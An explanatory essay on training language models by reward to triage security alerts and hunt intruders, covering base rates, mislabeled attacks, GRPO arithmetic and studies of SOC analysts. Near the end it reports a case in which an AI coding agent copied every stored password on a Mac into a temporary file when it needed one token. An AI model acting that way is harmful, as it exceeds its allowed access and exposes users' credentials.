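# Scarce ground truth for training AI to detect intrusions and hunt for threats

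## How intrusions are detected and what a training reward requires

Intrusion detection means watching computers and networks for signs that someone has broken in. Software for it has been on sale since the 1990s. In threat hunting, people search the same records for intruders the software missed. AI developers would like language models to do both jobs, and one of the main ways to make a model good at a job is to let it try many times and reward the attempts that succeed. This requires a way to tell success from failure, which is often missing in intrusion detection because organisations do not know for certain which of their past activity was an attack.

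### A stolen password, from login to hunt

Suppose an attacker tricks a company accountant into typing her password on a fake web page, then uses it to log in to the company's VPN, the service through which staff reach the internal network from outside. The attacker needs no software flaw or malware. MITRE, a non-profit American research organisation, keeps a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Its entry for this method, *Valid Accounts* (2017), notes that attackers may avoid malware to make themselves harder to detect. The entry lists dozens of real users of the method. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group, relies mainly on valid passwords to keep its access to a network. The Sandworm Team used valid accounts to move through a corporate network during the 2015 attack on Ukraine's electric power.

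Windows records a successful login under event code 4624 and a failed one under 4625. The VPN server records the account name, time and source address, and each program the attacker starts after logging in may add another record. Security people call these records telemetry. In a larger company, a team called the security operations centre (SOC) monitors this telemetry and responds to attacks.

Software, not a person, reads all of it and raises an alert when activity looks like an attack. For stolen passwords, MITRE's *Detection of Valid Account Abuse Across Platforms* (2025) suggests looking for logins outside working hours, repeated failures at the second login step (such as a code from a phone), and "impossible travel", meaning two logins from places too far apart for one person to have made both. If someone logs in as the accountant from Leeds at five and from Singapore at six, the SOC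 gets an alert.

An analyst now has to decide whether to close the alert or investigate it, a decision called triage. The alert usually contains only basic facts, as Scarfone and Mell (2007) explain in *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)*, a handbook from the US standards agency NIST. The analyst has to find the rest. If the accountant has installed a privacy tool that routes her traffic through Singapore, the alert was a benign trigger, meaning the rule fired correctly on activity with a legitimate explanation. But if she doesn't answer the phone and forty more alerts are waiting, the analyst may close this one on a guess. In both cases the analyst marks the ticket "benign", and somebody may later use it to train a model.

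A more careful attacker might log in at ten in the morning through a rented server in Leeds and trigger no detection rule. Finding this intruder takes a threat hunt, which is a search that starts without an alert. The hunter begins with a guess, for instance that somebody is using stolen VPN passwords, and checks three months of logins for accounts that suddenly connected to many machines or that belong to people who have left the company. MITRE warns about such dormant accounts because their owners are no longer around to notice odd activity. If the hunter finds nothing, either there was no intruder or the hunter looked in the wrong place.

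### Signatures, anomalies and ATT&CK

Signature detection compares each event with a list of patterns taken from known attacks. Scarfone and Mell give the example of an e-mail with the subject "Free pictures!" and an attachment called freepics.exe, both signs of a known piece of malware. The method is simple and very good at finding what is on the list, but if the attacker renames the file freepics2.exe, the signature no longer matches. The method also fails on multi-step attacks when no single step clearly indicates an attack. A login with the accountant's stolen password may not match any signature either, because the password is correct.

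Anomaly detection works from the other end. The software observes a network for some days or weeks, builds a profile of normal activity, and then flags large departures from it. It can therefore catch attacks that nobody has seen before. It also flags a good deal of harmless oddity: if a maintenance job moves large files once a month and the observation period missed it, the next run sets off an alert. The opposite mistake is quieter. An attacker who is already inside while the software builds its profile becomes part of what the software treats as normal, and Scarfone and Mell call this a common problem. Some products keep adjusting the profile to avoid going stale, but then a patient attacker can raise the level of malicious activity slowly enough for the profile to absorb it. They add that analysts often struggle to work out why an anomaly alert fired, or whether it was right. (Their handbook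 is old, but NIST never finished its 2012 revision of Scarfone and Mell and has since retired the draft.)

Many teams use the names for attackers' actions in ATT&CK, the catalogue that contains the *Valid Accounts* entry. MITRE (2026) describes it as a knowledge base of adversary tactics and techniques "grounded in real-world observations". A tactic is something an attacker wants at some stage, such as getting in or gaining higher privileges, and a technique is a way of getting it. Using a valid account is technique T1078, which serves several tactics. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the October 2026 version has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for company networks. Entries list groups that have used the technique and telemetry in which it may appear. The analyst can file the Singapore login under T1078 if it was an attack, but cannot tell from the entry whether it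 was.

### Labels, ground truth and the scoring of a detector

Take an invented day on which a company records 10,000 logins, ten of them by attackers. A detector flags 50.

| | Attack | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 42 | 50 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 9,948 | 9,950 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged items that are attacks (8 of 50, or 16%). Recall is the share of attacks that the detector flags (8 of 10, or 80%). The false positive rate is the share of benign items that it wrongly flags (42 of 9,990, or about 0.4%). Precision can be this low even when the false positive rate is low because attacks are so rare. Tuning the detector to reduce false positives usually makes it miss more attacks, and tuning it to miss fewer attacks usually adds false positives. Scarfone and Mell write that many organisations accept more false positives in order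 to miss fewer attacks.

The columns of the table are ground truth, meaning what actually happened. A SOC has only labels, which mark records or alerts as "attack" or "benign" and can be wrong. This makes recall much harder to estimate than precision. Analysts can estimate precision by investigating the 50 flagged logins, which is tedious, but to estimate recall they would also have to know which of the other 9,950 were attacks. If nobody examines those and the company treats them all as benign, the two missed attacks are not counted, and recall on the company's own labels comes to eight out of eight. A model trained on those labels would lose reward for flagging either of the missed attacks.

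### Training by reward

In reinforcement learning a model produces an answer, gets a number in return (the reward), and training then makes highly rewarded answers more likely. With language models the number often comes from a second model, trained to predict which answers people prefer. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open language models, replaced that second model with a program that checks the answer, and named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The reward was 10 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Written out, training maximises the average of

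v(x, y) − β · KL

where v(x, y) is the checker's score for answer y to prompt x, KL measures how far the model has drifted from its starting point, and β sets the price of drifting. The developers used roughly 30,000 prompts, either mathematics problems with known answers or instructions whose fulfilment a program could test. The smaller of two models rose from 84.3% to 87.6% on a set of school mathematics problems. The larger one stayed at 93.5%, where little room was left. When the developers added the preference model's scores back in on top of the checker's, the results got noisier.

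A check of this kind needs either an answer key or a test that a program can run. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) names mathematics, code, formal proofs, factual questions and games as fields that have one or the other. The reward is only as accurate as the key, so a checker that compares a triage verdict with a wrong label will reward the wrong verdict every time.

Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, is a common way of turning such scores into training. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, 64 in that work, and each answer gets a score. Training then compares each score with the rest of its group:

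advantage = (score − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If a model gives eight verdicts on the accountant's alert, two right (score 1) and six wrong (score 0), the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right verdict therefore gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. *DeepSeekMath* still used a learned model to produce the scores. The same company later trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with GRPO using only rule-based checks, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024).

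If all eight verdicts get the same score, whether all are right or all are wrong, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) discards such groups and keeps sampling until it has a full batch of groups with mixed scores. Adding this step to the method raised a model's score on a mathematics competition from 42% to 50%.

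Filtering keeps the batch useful, but the model still learns nothing from a prompt it always fails. *Minerva* (Alam, Piplai and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in training models to match security texts to standard identifiers such as ATT&CK's. If each attempt has probability p of being correct, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, which is about two in three for p = 5% and k = 8. In detection, many prompts are also too easy. A model that correctly labels an ordinary login benign in all eight attempts learns nothing from it, and nearly all logins are ordinary.

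### Checking an exploit and checking an all-clear

Attack skills suit this kind of training well. In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026), a model starts with limited access to a Linux machine and tries to become root, the account with full control. The main reward is +1 if the model verifiably becomes root and −1 otherwise.

Another popular task is to reproduce a known software flaw. CyberGym, a benchmark with over a thousand such tasks, gives the model the source code and a description of the bug. According to *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026), the model must then produce an input that crashes the vulnerable version of the program but not the patched version. *Mastermind* (2026) uses this test as a GRPO reward and adds smaller rewards for partial progress, so that even when every attempt in a group fails, some can score higher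 than others.

Tasks are plentiful. *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026) turns vulnerability reports into automatically checked exercises, and *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) draws on tens of thousands of confirmed bugs from OSS-Fuzz, a service that tests open-source programs by feeding them malformed inputs.

These checks sometimes go wrong. *MiMo-V2.6* notes that if a patch is incomplete, the patched program may crash too, and the check then rejects a correct answer. Unrelated changes between the two versions can also reverse the verdict. Its developers want a check that is "accurate, deterministic, and cheap", since the model learns from any error in it. But these are engineering faults, because the program is available and anyone who doubts a verdict can run it again and see what crashed.

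No single test can confirm that a network has no intruder. The check would have to cover every account and every machine over the whole period, including any where the attacker left no telemetry or deleted it. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) concerns attacks on AI models, but its point that "defensive claims are implicitly universal, whereas attack claims need only be existential" also applies to intrusion detection. One working exploit is enough to prove that a system can be broken into, but no number of innocent logins can prove that nobody has broken in, and a later discovery could prove that somebody had.

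People can confirm some detection verdicts. If the accountant was asleep in Leeds at the time of the Singapore login and has no privacy tool, the verdict "attack" is well supported. Most of the difficulty is with benign labels, which cover nearly all the records and often mean only that nobody found anything.

A detector's training reward can come from staged attacks or decoys, each of which supplies at least some of the correct labels. Whoever stages an attack knows which records belong to it, and any contact with a decoy is suspicious because no employee has reason to touch it. It is much less clear whether a model trained on these labels would also notice a careful intruder whose activity looks ordinary, such as a login from Leeds at ten in the morning.

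## Why rare attacks make detection hard to reward

Attacks produce only a tiny share of what computers record. Security researchers first saw the effects of this in alerts, most of which were false. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) argued that a detector's usefulness depends mainly on its false positive rate and much less on how many attacks it catches. The journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), gives the full calculation. The same arithmetic causes problems when the detector is a model that learns from rewards.

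### The chance that an alert is real

Recall is P(A|I), the probability that the detector raises an alert (A) given that an event belongs to an intrusion (I). The false positive rate is P(A|¬I), and the base rate is P(I). An analyst looking at an alert wants to know the detector's precision, P(I|A), which is the probability that the alert is real.

Alerts come from flagged attacks, which make up a share P(I) · P(A|I) of all events, and from wrongly flagged benign events, which make up P(¬I) · P(A|¬I). Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

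P(I|A) = P(I) · P(A|I) / [P(I) · P(A|I) + P(¬I) · P(A|¬I)]

By Bayes' rule, a detector with a low false positive rate can still produce mostly false alerts when attacks are rare. Suppose a network records a million events a day and 20 of them come from attacks, the base rate Axelsson assumed for a small site with a few dozen machines. A detector with recall 0.9 catches 18 of the 20. If its false positive rate is 0.001, it also flags about 1,000 of the 999,980 benign events, so fewer than 2% of its alerts are real.

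| False positive rate | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 18 | 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 0.001 | 18 | 1,000 | 1.8% |
| 0.0001 | 18 | 100 | 15% |
| 0.000018 | 18 | 18 | 50% |

Perfect recall would add only two true alerts a day, raising precision in the second row from 1.8% to 2.0%. For half of all alerts to be real, the detector can wrongly flag only about 18 benign events in a million.

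Axelsson assumed that people would tolerate an alarm that was wrong at most half the time, and he considered that limit generous. Nobody had tested this on security staff, so he relied on studies of operators in power stations and paper mills, most of whom would have lost faith in such an alarm. In the published tests he reviewed, the anomaly detectors had false positive rates at least ten times higher than his scenario allowed, while a few other systems came close to the allowed rate.

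He acknowledged that his base rate was a guess, and the result also depends on what counts as one event. Suppose the same million events come from 2,000 accounts, two of them under attack. A detector that judges each account's whole day, with the same recall and false positive rate as before, would raise about two true alerts and two false ones. Grouping events by account helps a great deal if the detector can keep its error rate that low, but a whole day of mixed activity is harder to judge than a single login.

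### Unusual activity and malicious activity

Reducing a detector's false positives is hard, for reasons Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson give in *Outside the Closed World* (2010). The paper examines why security teams seldom used machine learning to find anomalies in network traffic, even though it had done so well in other fields. They argue that machine learning is better at finding more of what it has already seen than at finding things that don't fit. A spam filter learns from many examples of both spam and ordinary mail, but an anomaly detector has examples of ordinary traffic only, and they would have to cover everything harmless that can happen. They rarely do, because network traffic varies enormously even when nothing is wrong.

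Sommer and Paxson also described a "semantic gap" between an anomaly and an attack. A detector may correctly flag a login as unusual for the accountant, but whether it is malicious depends on facts outside the statistics, such as her new privacy tool or the company's rules about travel. More data on her past logins will make it easier to tell whether a login is unusual, but won't settle whether it is malicious. An intruder's login can also be malicious but look normal, if it comes from Leeds at ten in the morning.

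Language models change this argument somewhat. Their training text covers both attacks and ordinary office software, so they can assess what an event means as well as how rare it is. Training them with rewards also uses examples of attacks, which makes detection the kind of task that Sommer and Paxson expected machine learning to do well. But such training works best for attacks that resemble the labelled examples, and it needs enough correctly labelled examples.

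### Rewarding a model that always answers "benign"

Suppose a model gets a reward of 1 when its verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise, and that, for now, every label is correct. On the million events above, the detector with recall 0.9 and false positive rate 0.001 misses two attacks and raises 1,000 false alerts, for a total of 1,002 mistakes. A model that always answers "benign" gets a higher total reward because it makes only 20 mistakes, even though it misses all 20 attacks.

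Compared with always answering "benign", a detector gains a point for each true alert and loses one for each false alert, so it scores higher only if more than half of its alerts are real. The last row of the table shows the break-even point, where the two policies make 20 mistakes each. A security team might gladly investigate ten alerts to find one intruder, but this reward would train the model to stop raising those alerts.

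Khanna, Nandan and colleagues (2026) at the security company CrowdStrike used a reward of this kind in *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models*. Their model did not end up always answering "benign", but its task was different. Judging from the reported scores, about six in ten detections in one of their test samples were malicious.

With rarer attacks the model also gets few chances to learn. If one alert in 10,000 is an attack, a batch of 320 alerts contains an attack with probability

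1 − 0.9999^320 ≈ 3%

Khanna and colleagues trained for 8,000 steps, with 48 alerts per step. If one alert in 10,000 were an attack, a run of that size would include about 38 attacks.

Even those attacks may contribute nothing to training, since GRPO learns only from groups of answers with mixed scores. A model that has drifted to answering "benign" 99% of the time will flag an attack at least once in eight attempts with probability 1 − 0.99^8, or about 8%. Multiplied by the 3%, this leaves roughly one batch in 400 with anything to learn from an attack. If the model never flags that kind of attack, GRPO has no correct answer to reinforce. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows this in a simplified mathematical model of GRPO, where an answer that starts with probability zero stays there.

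GRPO partly compensates by giving rare successes more weight. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) calculates that one rewarded answer in a group of 16 gets an advantage of √15, or about 3.87, while each rewarded answer gets 1 when half the group is rewarded. But this weighting doesn't make correct detections happen more often.

Discarding groups with identical scores, as DAPO does, can make the imbalance worse. Most of the remaining groups will be benign alerts on which the model sometimes raised a false alarm, and each of these pushes it towards "benign". Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) saw a similar effect outside security in *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text*. They trained a small language model to predict from hospital records whether patients would be readmitted. With filtering but no class balancing, the trained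 model predicted readmission for only 6% of patients, although 22% were readmitted. On legal contracts, training without balancing did not lower the classification score, even though the rarest class made up only 11%. One likely reason is that the contracts were much easier to classify, so defaulting to the common answer had less advantage. Intrusion detection is at a disadvantage in both respects, because attacks are far rarer than 11% and the evidence is often ambiguous.

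### Rewards from attacks with the wrong label

So far every label has been correct. Now suppose that ten logins follow the same pattern and all ten are attacks, but the security team has caught only three. The other seven are labeled "benign". If the model cannot tell the ten apart, it will learn from the majority of the labels that the pattern is harmless.

Rad and colleagues give a general condition for this. Let TPR be the probability that the checker rewards a right answer and FPR the probability that it rewards a wrong one. Learning then depends on

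J = TPR − FPR

When J is positive, training makes right answers more common, and noise mostly slows that improvement. When J is zero, the model drifts, and when J is negative, it gets steadily worse. In an experiment that trained a model to write Python programs using deliberately corrupted test results, accuracy began to fall once J dropped below zero.

If a share h of attacks are mislabeled "benign", a correct verdict on an attack earns the reward with probability 1 − h and a wrong one with probability h. So J = 1 − 2h, and training starts to make the model worse at detecting attacks once more than half of them are mislabeled. In the example, h is 0.7 and J is −0.4. Yet if 14 of the 20 attack events in the earlier million are mislabeled, 99.9986% of all labels are still correct, so an audit of random labels would almost certainly find no errors.

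Attacks usually stay hidden because they resemble ordinary activity, so reward errors are concentrated in the cases that a detector most needs to learn. Evidence that models can tolerate random reward errors in mathematics may therefore not carry over to detection. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, reports that one model trained with the rewards randomly reversed on 40% of questions still reached 72% on a mathematics test, against 76% with clean rewards. With 50% reversed, it learned nothing, and a different model collapsed at 30%.

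Wrong answer keys also do less harm in mathematics than in triage, because a model's own wrong answer will usually differ from the wrong key and earn no reward. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the model's most common answer served as the key. Only 37% of these keys were right at the start of training, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. Triage has only two possible verdicts, so a wrong verdict always matches a wrong label and is rewarded.

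When an attack is mislabeled as benign, GRPO's extra weight for rare successes pushes the detector toward the wrong answer. If the model correctly flags the attack in 15 of 16 attempts and answers "benign" once, the wrong answer gets an advantage of +3.87 and each right one gets −0.26.

### Oversampling and weighting

Showing the model more attacks, or making each one count for more, fixes the shortage of signal. When Zhou and colleagues filled each batch with equal numbers of readmitted and other patients, the collapse did not occur. *DISCO Balances the Scales* (2025) instead adjusts GRPO's rewards to suit imbalanced data.

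The place where the weight enters matters. In standard GRPO all the answers in a group concern the same alert, so multiplying the reward for attacks by a constant w multiplies every score in the group, their mean and their standard deviation alike:

(w · score − w · mean) / (w · standard deviation) = (score − mean) / standard deviation

The w cancels, so the weight has no effect. Gupta and Joshi note that corrections for noisy rewards have the same problem and must be applied after this step. The trainer can also apply the attack weight after it, or draw attacks more often. But if attacks are to make up half of a 384,000-prompt run and the company has only 38, each must appear about 5,000 times, and the model may well memorise the addresses and file names in them.

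Security teams can also reduce the imbalance before training by switching off the detection rules that produce the most false alerts. Teuwen, Baggen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Effect of Ruleset Tuning and Data Imbalance*, using alerts from an educational institution. The original data contained no incidents, so they added replayed attacks. They found that imbalance made an automatic alert classifier less accurate and its explanations less correct, and that tuning the rules could help with both. However, a rule that is switched off can no longer catch the occasional real attack.

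Training on balanced data causes problems when the model is used on real traffic. On a set that is half attacks, 95% of the alerts from a model with 95% recall and a 5% false positive rate are real. If one item in 10,000 is an attack, the same error rates produce about 526 false alerts for every true one. If the model outputs a probability, Bayes' rule can correct for the difference, so 99% confidence on the balanced set becomes about 1% in deployment. But the correction requires an accurate base rate, which a company with undetected attacks does not have, and probabilities that remain reliable at the extreme end of the scale. Thresholds can also become less accurate within a few weeks. Khanna and colleagues set theirs so that 98.0% of the alerts the system classified as benign with high confidence were benign, but on the following week's data the figure was 90.8%.

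Weighting does help with some wrong labels. In the example of the ten identical logins, counting each labelled attack three times gives the attack label a total weight of nine against seven, so the model learns to flag the pattern, including the hidden attacks. It will also flag any harmless logins that look the same. But if none of the logins by the careful intruder from Leeds is labelled an attack, giving other attacks more weight leaves all of those labels wrong. Gupta and Joshi found a similar limit in mathematics, where a correction for noisy rewards failed on wrong answers that followed the model's own errors, even when researchers supplied the true error rates. Only checking the labels again worked. Someone can redo a calculation, but the evidence about an old login may no longer exist. Statistical methods that correct for unlabelled attacks are meant to work without such a check,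 but they rely on assumptions about how many attacks are hidden and how much they resemble the known ones.

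## What the records of security teams show about alerts

Axelsson guessed his base rate, but a security team's own records allow a count, at least for alerts. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports such a count from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, which has thousands of servers, more than 17,000 active users and nine people working in its SOC.

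### 115 million alerts and 11 attacks

The researchers collected 115.6 million alerts that the centre's network monitor raised between April 2018 and July 2022. The monitor raised about 134,000 alerts a day up to August 2020. From December 2020, with better-tuned rules and a router that blocked some senders automatically, it raised about 25,000 a day. The router handled 45% of the later alerts, leaving nearly 14,000 a day for nine people.

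To find the alerts that belonged to real attacks, Yang and colleagues matched addresses and dates against the SOC's forensic reports. The reports covered 227 successful attacks since 2002, but only 11 fell in the same years as the alerts.

They defined four categories. In a true attack the intruder got in or did damage, and in an attack attempt the intruder tried and failed. They distinguished benign triggers, like the alert set off by the accountant's privacy tool, from false positives, a term they reserved for rules that fire wrongly on harmless activity. For the 14.4 million alerts of the later period, the count came out like this:

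| Reason for the alert | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Attack attempt | 3,948,645 | 27% |
| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 49% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 24% |

The table has no row for false positives because the researchers could not count them separately. Any false positives are in the unknown quarter, along with unrecognised attempts, unexplained benign triggers and possibly attacks that the SOC missed.

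The 1,114 alerts in the top row came from three attacks, which produced 1,101, 12 and 1 alerts. In the largest case, in November 2021, an attacker found a database open to the internet, with a user name that had no password, and got in at 3:42 a.m. without setting off an alert. Two minutes later the server began scanning hundreds of outside machines, and the alerts continued until an analyst cut the server off at 7:11. Yang and colleagues note that the break-in could have been difficult to detect if the attacker had stayed quiet. The 0.01% therefore mostly reflects how many alerts one intruder set off, and is not a rate of break-ins.

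The network alerts missed four of the 11 attacks entirely. In all four, the attacker used a real user's account, as in the accountant's case. The account owners noticed two of these attacks, and other tools or outside parties found the other two. Researchers log in to the centre from all over the world, so a foreign address there is weak evidence of an attack.

Investigating an attack after its discovery took 53 days on average and 253 at most, though only 28 attacks had the dates needed for these figures. A reward based on the forensic report would therefore arrive weeks or months after the verdict. Analysts established how the attacker got in for 78% of the 227 attacks, but when the attack began for only 54%. Without a start time, it is hard to decide which records to label "attack".

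These findings all come from one research facility. Part of its network is open to outsiders, whereas a company would normally have a strict firewall, so the mix of alerts elsewhere is probably different. The researchers also had no access to alerts from security software on individual machines, which might have caught some of the four hidden attacks.

### Two labels for four kinds of alert

Most training data has only two labels, "attack" and "benign", and failed attempts fit neither. At the centre, alerts from failed attempts outnumbered those from successful attacks by about 3,500 to one. If both kinds count as "attack", a model can flag every failed attempt, miss all 1,114 alerts from successful attacks and score a recall of 99.97%. If failed attempts count as "benign", training rewards the model for ignoring port scans and password guessing, even though the hijacked database server was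 doing both.

An alert often doesn't contain the information that separates a successful attack from a failed one. The attacker who broke into the database had scanned the centre on five days about a month earlier, setting off five alerts. Those scans count as failed attempts. The later visit succeeded because the target had no password.

Benign triggers cause similar trouble. About 2.7 million of them came from outside security firms testing the centre's defences with scans that deliberately resemble an attacker's. To recognise benign triggers, the researchers and two SOC analysts reviewed each alert type and compiled lists of permitted addresses, partly by hand. Even so, the most persistent apparent attacker in the data, active on 573 days, turned out to be an undocumented scanner that a member of the SOC had set up to test the blocking router. The router's decisions could not replace this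 work, because roughly four in ten of the alerts it blocked were benign triggers.

Yang and colleagues recommend that datasets distinguish between successful attacks, attempts and benign triggers. Microsoft's public GUIDE dataset makes some of these distinctions. *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (Freitas and Gharib, 2024) describes a million incidents that customers' analysts had graded as true positive, false positive or benign positive, with no separate grade for failed attacks.

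### What analysts call a false positive

The term "benign trigger" comes from an analyst interviewed for *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022). The researchers surveyed 20 practitioners and then interviewed 21 in seven SOCs. The paper's title comes from another interviewee, who said, "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives." The 99% figure was that person's estimate. The researchers concluded from the interviews that most such alerts were really benign triggers. For example, one rule correctly reports outdated versions of Java, but many companies knowingly run outdated Java.

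The boundary between benign triggers and false positives is not always clear. One customer sold a "drop table", apparently a folding side table, and every sale set off a rule that looks for the database command of the same name, which attackers use to delete data. Alahmadi and colleagues discuss this case under benign triggers. By Yang and colleagues' definition it looks more like a false positive, because the rule matched a product name rather than a command.

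Verdicts also depend on the analyst's employer. Analysts who monitor other companies' networks described pressure to pass on anything suspicious, since a missed attack could bring fines or make them look incompetent. In *REFINE*, Chen, Long and Wang (2026) took their labels from analysts' decisions at a large company and describe them as that company's standards, not universal ground truth. Those standards change over time. Once the company's firewall blocks a malicious address, analysts can dismiss an alert about it that they would earlier have escalated. Both verdicts are right when they are given, but training data that includes both has the same alert with opposite labels.

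### How often two analysts agree

For *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026), Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese gave 12 analysts at a European SOC six real cases from its records. The analysts had their usual tools and 30 minutes in total to decide whether each alarm was real and write down why. They gave the right verdict in 60 of 72 answers (83%), but only 22 answers also had a correct explanation. In one case, 11 analysts recognised a false alarm and only one could explain it. The researchers suspect that many verdicts were based on intuition. The analysts had only five minutes per case, though, and the researchers accept that some may have understood more than they managed to write. In a smaller experiment that the paper cites, four analysts took a median of ten minutes per alert and got 36 of 40 right.

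The published answers also show how often the analysts agreed with each other. Pairing up everyone who answered a given case yields 363 comparisons, and the two verdicts match in 281 of them (77%). Some of these matches are luck. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. About 35% of the verdicts were "real alarm", so p_e is 0.35² + 0.65², or about 0.55. Kappa for the pooled pairs is about 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Moosmann and colleagues chose the cases to vary in difficulty, so analysts probably agree more often on an ordinary day's alerts.

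The engineers who labelled simulated incidents for the benchmark *SIR-Bench* (2026) did much better, with 94% agreement and a kappa of 0.87. But the second engineer reviewed the first one's label, which makes agreement more likely.

When attacks are rare, a high percentage of agreement means very little. Suppose two analysts review 1,000 alerts and each calls ten of them attacks, but only five are the same. They agree on 99% of the alerts, yet kappa is only 0.49. *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (2022) reports a real case from a neighbouring field, in which reviewers of a code scanner's alerts agreed 98.3% of the time but had a low kappa. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) warns against blaming the reviewers for this, because kappa drops whenever one category dominates. Even if the reviewers aren't at fault, the disagreement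 is still a problem for anyone training a model, since the analysts in the example disagree about ten of the 15 alerts that either of them called an attack.

Some disagreements are more about categories than evidence. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, built an AI assistant for a university SOC and compared its draft verdicts with the analysts' final ones on 108 tickets. The verdicts matched on 72 tickets and contradicted each other on seven, where the assistant had written "malicious" and the analyst closed the ticket as benign. Only one of the seven was a clear mistake by the assistant. In four others, the firewall had already dropped traffic that matched an attack signature, so the analysts saw no remaining threat. Yang and colleagues would probably call these attack attempts, which would make each side partly right. The analysts had read the drafts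 before deciding, so these numbers may understate how often they would have disagreed if they had judged the tickets independently.

Analysts used local knowledge to settle many of the remaining tickets. The assistant was undecided on 40 alerts, and analysts closed 26 of those as benign. Fifteen of the 26 were the same alert about a tunnelling service. Students at the university commonly use that service, but none of the assistant's tools could look this up. The analysts also deleted the assistant's expressions of doubt from 26 tickets before filing them, so a model trained on those tickets would learn from verdicts firmer than the evidence supported.

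### Rewarding a model for matching an analyst

Suppose a model gets a reward of 1 whenever its verdict matches one analyst's. Excluding blank answers, the analysts in Moosmann and colleagues' experiment were right 87% of the time. Rad and colleagues' J would then be 0.87 − 0.13 = 0.74, so training should still work, but more slowly.

Verdicts on individual alerts can be much less accurate than the average. Three of the 12 analysts dismissed an alert about a machine that had tried to contact an attacker's server, so J for that alert is 0.5. Another alert concerned an internal load balancer, a machine that distributes network traffic, which had sent out a flood of Windows connectivity checks. Moosmann and colleagues list this alert as a trivial false positive, and nine analysts agreed. But a footnote in the same paper describes it as a true alarm, because a load balancer should never have sent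 such traffic. If the footnote is right, nine of the 12 verdicts were wrong and J is −0.5, so training on them would teach the model to dismiss such alerts. The analysts' total would also fall from 60 correct answers to 54.

A majority vote among several analysts helps when each is usually right and their mistakes are independent, but it cannot correct an error that most of them share. If each analyst is right 87% of the time, a majority of three is right about 95% of the time. If each has only a 25% chance of being right, as the footnote's reading implies for the load balancer, the majority is right just 16% of the time. Freitas and Gharib use a similar majority rule when an incident has conflicting grades, with ties going to "true positive".

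### Uninvestigated alerts and alerts from AI agents

Many alerts never get a verdict. Estimates of the share vary widely and come largely from companies that sell to security teams. Prophet Security, a vendor of AI tools for SOCs, surveyed 250 security professionals and found that 28% of alerts go uninvestigated, according to Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026). Vectra AI, another vendor, surveyed 1,450 and put the figure at 63%, as reported in Techzine's *AI does not save SOC teams from the signal-to-noise malaise*. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026), a paper from the training organisation SANS, puts it at nearly half in many organisations.

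These sources may not be counting the same thing. The supercomputing centre got 25,000 alerts a day, but *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) reports that the median organisation in Prophet's survey gets roughly 100. In the same survey, 60% of respondents said that an alert nobody had investigated later became a serious incident. This is a share of respondents, not of alerts, so it gives no error rate. But if the respondents are right, some uninvestigated alerts are real attacks.

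Companies' own AI agents are now a new source of benign alerts. *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (Fishbein, 2026) reports that the security vendor Intezer reviewed 16.9 million alerts, of which about 73,000 (0.43%) were related to the use of AI tools. The monthly number of these AI-related alerts rose by 685% between February and June 2026. Intezer classed 94.1% of them as noise, 5.8% as genuine risks and 0.02%, or about 15 alerts, as real attacks. It traced none of the confirmed attacks to a company's own agent. The real attack activity it describes was phishing e-mail that used the names of well-known AI companies.

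In one case, the genuine installer for Anthropic's Claude desktop app set off a ransomware alert. In another, an AI coding agent that needed a single access token copied every password stored on a Mac into a temporary file. Fishbein counts the password copy as a risk. It doesn't fit well into any of Yang and colleagues' four categories, because no attacker was involved but few security teams would call it acceptable.

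AI agents also make it harder to confirm an attack by asking the user. Fishbein points out that suspicious activity an employee knew nothing about used to be a strong sign that somebody had taken over her machine. Now an accountant can tell an analyst that she was asleep and ran nothing, and the activity may still come from an AI agent working on a task she gave it the day before.

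## Intrusions found late or never

The supercomputing centre could label its 11 attacks only because somebody eventually noticed them. Dwell time is the time between a break-in and its discovery. During this period, records of the intruder's activity are marked "benign" or not marked at all, and a model trained on them learns to treat the intrusion as benign.

### Dwell time in Mandiant's investigations

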